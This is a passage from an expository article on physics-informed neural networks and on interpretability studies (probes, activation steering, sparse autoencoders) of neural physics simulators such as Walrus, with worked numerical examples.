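The curriculum used the same network, so the network was large enough to represent the solution, and standard training had failed to find it. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for a mixture of convection and diffusion. A network could fit the solution when trained on data but failed when trained on the equation instead.

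Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that the training error, as a function of the network's weights, forms a smooth valley at low speeds but becomes rugged at high speeds, where training gets stuck. A calculation for $\beta = 30$ and $\lambda = 1$ shows part of the difficulty. A network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the convection equation exactly but misses the starting pattern, which gives a training error of 0.5. A network that outputs $\sin(x - 29t)$ has the right starting pattern and nearly the right speed, but it violates the equation by $\cos(x - 29t)$, whose average square is also 0.5. The training error is therefore the same for the nearly correct wave as for a flat line.

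The reported errors fit this explanation. A flat line has a relative error of 100 per cent on this problem, close to the 96 per cent in the table. *Parameterized Physics-informed Neural Networks for Parameterized PDEs* (2024) used the starting pattern $1 + \sin x$, for which a flat prediction of 1 has a relative error of 58 per cent. At speed 30, the standard network's error was 57 per cent. The paper's method, which uses a single network for a range of coefficients, reduced it to 9 per cent.

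Another fix is to solve the equation in short stretches of time, using the end of each stretch as the starting pattern for the next. Krishnapriyan and colleagues tried this on an equation that combines diffusion with a chemical reaction, and in one case it cut the error from 94 to 2.4 per cent. With these methods, physics-informed networks can do better than the failures of 2021 suggest. Standard training remains unreliable, however. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, used it on convection at speed 30 and again got an error of 98 per cent.

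### Does the equation appear in the activations?

Patil and colleagues also looked inside the networks that succeeded. One of their test cases was Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid with viscosity $\nu$:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + u\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = \nu\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}.$$

They used linear probes to look for the equation's terms in the last hidden layer. To keep the probes from merely recovering the network's own output, they calculated the true terms from independent solutions. They ran the same probes on untrained networks and on networks trained on other equations.

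For one version of Burgers' equation, the probe recovered the diffusion term with an $R^2$ of 0.99, while 95 per cent of the comparison networks scored below 0.15. The researchers wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five were correct. In a network that failed on fast convection, one feature encoded little more than the time, although it had seemed to follow the moving pattern.

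The comparison networks show that not every network of this shape contains the terms, but a simpler explanation could still be that the terms describe the shape of the solution. The diffusion term is proportional to the solution's curvature, so any network that fits a curve with a sharp front may need features concentrated around that front. Patil and colleagues found that a simple formula using position, time and the network's output recovered the diffusion terms only partly, with an $R^2$ of 0.36 to 0.70. But they didn't probe a network trained on the values of the same solution without the equation. If that network encoded the terms equally well, the result would reflect knowledge of one solution more than of the law.

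In physics-informed training, the software computes these terms outside the network by differentiating the network's formula and combining the derivatives, so the network doesn't need to calculate them internally.

### Estimating unknown coefficients

We can learn something new from physics-informed networks when part of the equation is unknown. Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis popularized the method in a 2019 paper, which presented it as a way to solve both forward and inverse problems. A forward problem is to solve a known equation, while an inverse problem is to use measurements to find unknown quantities in the equation, such as the heat coefficient $\nu$.

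To find $\nu$, the researcher makes it adjustable and trains it together with the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\nu) = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_i\big(\hat u(x_i,t_i) - u_i\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{N_f}\sum_j r(x_j,t_j)^2, \qquad r = \hat u_t - \nu\,\hat u_{xx}.$$

The first sum now compares the network with measured temperatures $u_i$, and $r$ is the amount by which the network violates the heat equation. If the network fits the temperatures well, the second sum is smallest when $\nu$ matches the ratio of the temperature's rate of change to its curvature. For example, where the temperature is falling at 0.2 and the curvature is −2, $\nu$ must be 0.1.

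The measurements have to contain the information. If the whole ring has the same temperature, both derivatives are zero and every value of $\nu$ fits. A wrong equation can also give a perfect fit and a wrong coefficient. Suppose the ring loses heat to the air as well, so that

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = 0.1\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} - 0.05\,u.$$

A pattern of $\cos x$ then decays at a rate of $0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15$. A physics-informed network trained with the plain heat equation could match this exactly by setting $\nu$ to 0.15, and the fit would not reveal the mistake. Adding measurements of a $\cos 2x$ pattern would reveal it, because the true decay rate is 0.45, while the heat equation with $\nu = 0.15$ predicts 0.6.

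### Searching for unstable singularities

The same approach can find an unknown number without any measurements. A singularity forms when a solution becomes infinitely large or steep in a finite time. Burgers' equation without viscosity has a simple example, because faster parts of the fluid catch up with slower ones ahead. Close to the singularity, at time $t = 1$, the solution can take the form

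$$u(x,t) = (1-t)^{\lambda}\,U(y), \qquad y = \frac{x}{(1-t)^{1+\lambda}}.$$

The profile $U$ keeps its shape while it shrinks onto a point, and $\lambda$ (here an unknown rate, unrelated to the training weight) sets how fast it does so. Substituting this into the equation removes time and leaves

$$-\lambda U + \big((1+\lambda)y + U\big)\frac{dU}{dy} = 0.$$

A physics-informed network can represent $U$, with $\lambda$ as an adjustable number. A perfectly smooth $U$ exists only for $\lambda = 1/2, 1/4, 1/6$ and so on. The profile for $\lambda = 1/2$ is stable, so a slightly altered starting pattern still ends in the same kind of singularity. The other profiles are unstable, so almost any small change leads the solution away from them. A simulation that moves forward in time will usually miss an unstable singularity because even rounding errors divert the solution. A network that solves for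 the profile directly avoids this problem because it takes no time steps.

*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) applied this idea to fluid equations whose profiles have no known formula, including the equations for flow through a porous material. It combined physics-informed networks with a more precise training method and found new families of unstable singularities. For some, the remaining error was close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) continued the work on profiles with very steep sections. Such accuracy matters because proving that an exact solution lies near the computed one generally requires a tiny error.

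The networks found profiles and rates that mathematicians had not found, but researchers supplied the equation in every case, so these are discoveries about what known equations imply. This kind of search also does not require a neural network, since *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations* (2026) looks for singularities with adaptive numerical methods.

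### Finding a term nobody included

The ring that loses heat to the air shows how the two kinds of network could complement each other. Suppose a researcher doesn't know about the heat loss but has measured many starting patterns and what each became one unit of time later. The stripped-down neural operator would learn multipliers of 0.861, 0.638 and 0.387 for the first three frequencies, which correspond to decay rates of 0.15, 0.45 and 0.95.

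These rates aren't proportional to $k^2$, so the plain heat equation must be wrong. But the gaps between them, 0.3 and 0.5, are in the ratio 3 : 5, as are the gaps between 1, 4 and 9. The rates therefore fit $0.1k^2 + 0.05$, where the first term represents diffusion and the second the missing heat loss. The researcher could then add the heat-loss term to a physics-informed network and estimate both coefficients from a few scattered measurements, which a grid-based neural operator couldn't easily use.

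In this example, the researcher finds the formula for the new term, using evidence from the neural operator. The network itself would still have only a list of multipliers, with none for a frequency missing from its data. The method also works only if the equation is linear. In Burgers' equation, which is nonlinear, what happens to one wave depends on all the others, so no wave has a fixed multiplier.

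Most neural operators also learn from simulations, and the people who wrote the simulator already knew the equation. Recovering that equation from the network can test the network, but researchers learn nothing new about heat or fluids. For that, they would need to train on measurements of a system whose equation is in doubt, with initial conditions varied enough to distinguish between the possible terms.

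## What do interpretability tools find inside networks trained on simulations?

Researchers have examined the internal computations of Walrus more directly than those of any other physics foundation model. Walrus had some of the best scores on long predictions. It has 1.3 billion parameters (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026, *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*) and was trained on nineteen physical scenarios, from astrophysics and plasmas to sound and ordinary fluids.

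Walrus takes several successive frames of a simulation and predicts how each quantity, such as velocity or pressure, will change by the next frame. For a two-dimensional flow, it divides every frame into 32 × 32 patches, each with its own list of activations. Forty transformer blocks update these lists in turn, combining information across time and space. A decoder then converts the result back into physical quantities.

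The two main studies of Walrus's activations both used a shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past one another and may roll up into vortices. The simulation follows

$$\frac{\partial \vec u}{\partial t} + \vec u\cdot\nabla\vec u = -\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2\vec u, \qquad \nabla\cdot\vec u = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial t} + \vec u\cdot\nabla s = D\,\nabla^2 s.$$

The first two are the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid with velocity $\vec u$, pressure $p$ and viscosity $\nu$. The third describes the concentration $s$ of a tracer, such as dye, that the flow carries along and that spreads at a rate set by $D$. The dye doesn't affect the flow, because $s$ doesn't appear in the first two equations.

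### Steering a simulated flow

Steering is a kind of intervention that researchers developed for language models. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to find the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and add it to the activations while the model generates text.

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) applied this to Walrus in *Physics Steering*. They averaged the activations in its last block over simulations with vortices, then subtracted the average over simulations of smooth, layered (laminar) flows. If three activations average (3, 1, 2) with vortices and (1, 1, 1) without, the difference is (2, 0, 1). At every step of a new rollout, they added $\alpha$ times this difference to the activations, then rescaled the result to the activations' original overall size.

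Subtracting the vortex direction gradually smoothed out two large vortices. This alone is weak evidence, because Walrus predicts changes between frames, and an edit that set every change to zero would also keep a vortex from forming. But adding the direction to a laminar flow produced vortices, which were well formed at $\alpha$ of about 0.4 to 0.5. A direction for diffusion made the boundary between fluid layers fuzzier or sharper. A third direction, from identical simulations recorded at different frame rates, made a vortex form earlier or later.

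Fear and colleagues then tried the vortex and speed directions on other systems. In these tests they usually averaged the difference over all positions, which removes any information about where the vortices were.

| System | Direction added | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex | Convection starts earlier and grows larger |
| Gas with shock waves | Vortex | More and larger swirls, especially along the shocks |
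| Gas with shock waves | Speed | Shocks move faster, and some new swirls appear |
| Two reacting chemicals | Vortex | Small moving spots turn into spirals |

They judged these results by looking at images of the output. They report no measurements of vorticity and no comparison with random directions of the same size.

### Does a steered flow still obey the equations?

Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus adds a realistic disturbance and then simulates it correctly, follows altered but consistent physics, or merely makes the picture look more like a vortex. They leave the question open, but find it encouraging that all the fields change together and that swirls appear where expected.

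In two dimensions, the Navier–Stokes equations have only one solution for a given starting flow and viscosity. If the unsteered prediction was correct, a steered prediction that adds a vortex must violate the equations somewhere, as if something had pushed the fluid or changed its viscosity. Walrus outputs both velocity and pressure, so researchers could substitute the steered frames into the equations and measure the violation. Fear and colleagues don't report such a test.

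In their diffusion experiment, the two groups of simulations had the same viscosities and differed only in $D$, the rate at which the dye spreads. According to the equations, raising $D$ should blur the dye without changing the flow. But adding the diffusion direction also smoothed the velocity and widened the regions of low pressure. The direction seems to represent something like general smoothness, which a more viscous fluid would also have, rather than the dye's diffusion term specifically.

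The vortex direction is similarly broad. Both groups of flows used to compute it include all four Reynolds numbers (ratios of inertia to viscosity) in the data, so it reflects differences in the flows' appearance more than differences in viscosity. The reacting chemicals have no fluid velocity, so the spirals there can't come from the Navier–Stokes equations. A general representation of spiral shapes would explain that result better.

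The choice of layer to edit also matters. Patil and colleagues point out that the output of their physics-informed networks is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. Removing a feature from that layer changes the output exactly where the feature was active, in the same pattern however strong the edit. This reveals little about how the network uses the feature, so they also intervened in earlier layers.

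Walrus's decoder is more complicated, but adding a stored pattern just before it could still come close to drawing a vortex on the frame. When Fear and colleagues kept a separate value for each position in the vortex direction and subtracted it from the activations for a laminar flow, the pressure field inverted instead of flattening. This suggests that the direction stores a spatial pattern more than it controls the amount of rotation. Averaging the direction over positions removed the inversion, but the vortices were smaller and less well formed, even with stronger steering.

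Walrus processes each steered frame again at the next step, so its own dynamics may contribute a good deal. One could test this by stopping the steering after a few frames and running both Walrus and an accurate solver from the latest frame. If the two agreed, Walrus would be simulating the new vortex correctly.

### More than 20,000 features

A sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once, without a list of concepts chosen in advance. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as

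$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_k$ is a fixed direction called a feature, and $z_k$ measures how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps most of the $z_k$ at zero. Single activations often respond to several unrelated things, and the hope is that each feature will respond to only one.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on block 20 of Walrus, halfway through the network. It expanded 2,816 activations into 22,528 features and allowed 32 to be active in each patch. Walrus made only one-step predictions from true frames, so accumulated errors could not affect the results.

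To choose which features to examine, they compared them with enstrophy, the total squared vorticity of the flow:

$$\mathcal E = \int \omega^2\,dx\,dy, \qquad \omega = \frac{\partial u_y}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial u_x}{\partial y}.$$

Fluid turning rigidly at one radian per second has vorticity $\omega = 2$, so each unit of area contributes 4 to the enstrophy. At twice the speed it contributes 16, and the direction of rotation makes no difference.

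In one simulation, the best feature's total activation had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the time steps to estimate the correlation expected by chance, which gave a threshold of 0.30. About a tenth of the features exceeded it (a figure caption gives 6 per cent), and the researchers conclude that correlation with enstrophy does little to identify the features that matter.

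The threshold is probably also too low. Enstrophy falls steadily in this flow as viscosity weakens the vortices, so any feature that fades steadily will correlate with it, even one that responds only to the spreading dye. Shuffling destroys the steady trend, which makes ordinary correlations look exceptional. Patil and colleagues rejected shuffled controls for a similar reason, after finding that every concept they tried passed easily. An untrained copy of Walrus would be a better control.

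The features' roles were also inconsistent across time steps and simulations. At time step 15, the same features marked the same bands of dye in two simulations whose viscosities differed fivefold, but they no longer did so at later steps. In a third simulation, even the features that best matched enstrophy formed no coherent pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald acknowledge that the autoencoder or the choice of layer may be responsible.

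Walrus's output also had a systematic fault. The one-step errors were too small to see, but the predicted flow had too little energy at medium wavelengths and too much at short ones.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies can both be right because they used different methods. Fear and colleagues averaged over many simulations to get one direction in the last block, and tested it by using it to change the output. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald divided the activations of a middle block into thousands of features and looked for correlations, without changing any of the features.

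Suppose a vortex drifts from left to right, and one feature responds to vortices on the left, another to vortices in the middle and a third to vortices on the right. Each feature switches on and off as the vortex passes, so none has a stable role. But their sum stays constant, and steering along it could add or remove vortices anywhere. Researchers could test this explanation by training a sparse autoencoder on the last block and counting how many of its features make up the vortex direction. They could also try steering at block 20.

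The two papers differ more in their conclusions. Fear and colleagues say their results increase confidence that such models learn "genuine physical principles", while Rosenfeld and Sonnewald advise caution about any claim of what the models have learned.

### A vortex is not a law

A vortex is a pattern that appears in some flows. The Navier–Stokes equations determine how every flow of this kind changes, with or without a vortex. A network could represent vortices well enough to add and remove them but lack the right rule for how fast they decay.

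The two Walrus studies found evidence of concepts such as vortices, smoothness and speed, but neither shows that Walrus calculates the terms $\vec u\cdot\nabla\vec u$ and $\nu\nabla^2\vec u$, or anything equivalent. Patil and colleagues found individual terms of an equation in their networks' activations, but they had trained those networks using the equation.

A test of the law would have to compare numbers, as the tests of the radar network against the Doppler law did. For example, a regular array of vortices with $\omega = \cos kx + \cos ky$ keeps its shape under the Navier–Stokes equations, while its enstrophy falls to $e^{-2\nu k^2 t}$ of its initial value. The table gives this fraction for two vortex sizes when $\nu t = 0.1$, and again with the viscosity doubled.

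| | Large vortices ($k=1$) | Small vortices ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original viscosity | 0.819 | 0.449 |
| Doubled viscosity | 0.670 | 0.202 |

If researchers found a direction that represented viscosity, steering along it at a single strength should move both factors to their new values. A direction that only made the picture smoother would be unlikely to change both correctly.

### Steering with measured effects

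In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) measured the effect of steering a graph network that simulates flow past a cylinder, where vortices break away in a regular cycle. Such a simulator can predict the right vortices at the wrong times. They looked for pairs of sparse features that follow the cycle a quarter of a period apart, like a sine and a cosine. Rotating a pair by an angle $\delta$ turns $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ into $(\cos(\theta+\delta), \sin(\theta+\delta))$, which moves the cycle forward without changing its strength.

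The goal was to advance the flow by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. Rotating sparse features removed 26.1 per cent of the squared error, compared with 16.0 per cent for principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) and 4.1 per cent for the raw activations. Adding a constant to the sparse features, the closest equivalent to what worked in Walrus, had no effect. Holding them at a fixed value made the squared error almost six times as large.

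Even after the correction, the remaining error was 99 per cent as large as the target velocities. Hu and colleagues also chose their settings on the same trajectory they used for the test, and they tried only one type of flow. The result suggests that sparse features can isolate the timing of a cycle, but timing is a property of one kind of motion, and the same rotation would shift any regular oscillation, whatever law produced it.

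A model trained on real particle collisions allowed a more exact measurement. In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) studied a network that generates the energies and directions of particles, including pairs of muons. Some pairs come from the decay of a Z boson, and the mass calculated from their energies and directions clusters around 91 GeV. Changing the activations along difference-of-means directions altered the results in ways that made no physical sense. The researchers instead calculated which changes in the activations would shift the masses that were near 91 GeV while having little effect on the others.

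Steering along this new direction moved the fitted Z mass to values from 62 to 131 GeV. Steering along random directions of the same length left it at 89 to 92 GeV. With gentle steering along the new direction, the spectrum below 60 GeV changed by less than 4 per cent on average. The network seems to use this direction, because removing it from the activations made the Z peak about 18 per cent broader, compared with 1 to 4 per cent for random directions.

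But the method was designed to find a direction that moves this mass, and part of the network's training explicitly rewarded correct masses. The peak also broadened more than a change of mass alone would explain. The experiment is good evidence that the network has a usable representation of one particle's mass, which is one quantity in the laws of particle physics.

### When a network learns about collisions

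Researchers can also follow a network during training to see when an ability appears. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the motion of 64 discs in a box. Overlapping discs push each other apart with a damped spring force. A program adds gravity and updates the velocities and positions, so the network only predicts the accelerations from contacts.

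Hitchcock and colleagues asked how the network would respond to data with slightly more collisions. They gave each state $x$ a weight of $e^{h\psi(x)}$, where $\psi$ is the total collision force. With $h = 0.01$, a state with a total force of 40 counts 1.49 times as much as a state with none. The susceptibility is

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb E_w\big[\phi(w)\big]\Big|_{h=0}.$$

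Here $\phi$ is the prediction error, $n\beta$ is a constant, and the average is over many slightly altered copies of the network, with more weight on those that fit the reweighted data. A shift towards collisions raises the average error if $\chi$ is positive and lowers it if $\chi$ is negative.

When the researchers altered only the attention heads, the susceptibility $\chi$ was positive early in training and turned negative just as the error on colliding discs fell sharply. Information can pass between discs in this network only through attention, so a rule for collisions should develop in the heads. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat.

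The sign change shows when the new ability appeared and links it to the attention heads, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the spring law or a heuristic. The error on colliding discs is a simpler way to tell when the ability appeared.

Susceptibilities were more informative in a second experiment, where a transformer learned to generate random grid patterns with a connected path from bottom to top. They suggested that training on sparser patterns would help it learn about paths more effectively. Retraining with more of these patterns did speed up learning. The ordinary error and the size of its gradient had not shown this benefit as clearly.

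### Similar maps of the same galaxies

If different networks represent the same objects in similar ways, they may have learned the same underlying physics. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that larger networks tend towards a shared representation of reality, and researchers have reported such similarities among chemical language models and models of the forces between atoms.

Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, tested what such a similarity implies. They gave 36 pretrained models, most of them general image models, observations of the same astronomical objects from different surveys. For each object, they listed the 20 others with the most similar activations in each survey and counted how many appeared on both lists. All 139 comparisons between surveys showed more overlap than chance somewhere in the network.

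They then fitted linear probes for redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that astronomers use to estimate its distance. Across 31 models, probes fitted and tested on images from the same survey had an average $R^2$ of 0.503. When they applied each probe to the same model's activations for another survey's images, every $R^2$ was negative, with a median of −1.43, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the average redshift.

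For example, suppose galaxies with redshifts 1, 2 and 3 have activations of $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$ in one survey and $(0,1)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,3)$ in the other. Each galaxy has the same neighbours in both surveys, but a probe that reads the first number predicts zero for all three galaxies in the second, which gives an $R^2$ of −6. A new probe could still read the redshift from the second survey's activations.

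The failed transfer therefore means that models with matching neighbours can still encode physical information differently, not that they lack it. Most of the overlap in neighbours remained after Duraphe and colleagues removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so most of it must come from other properties of the images.
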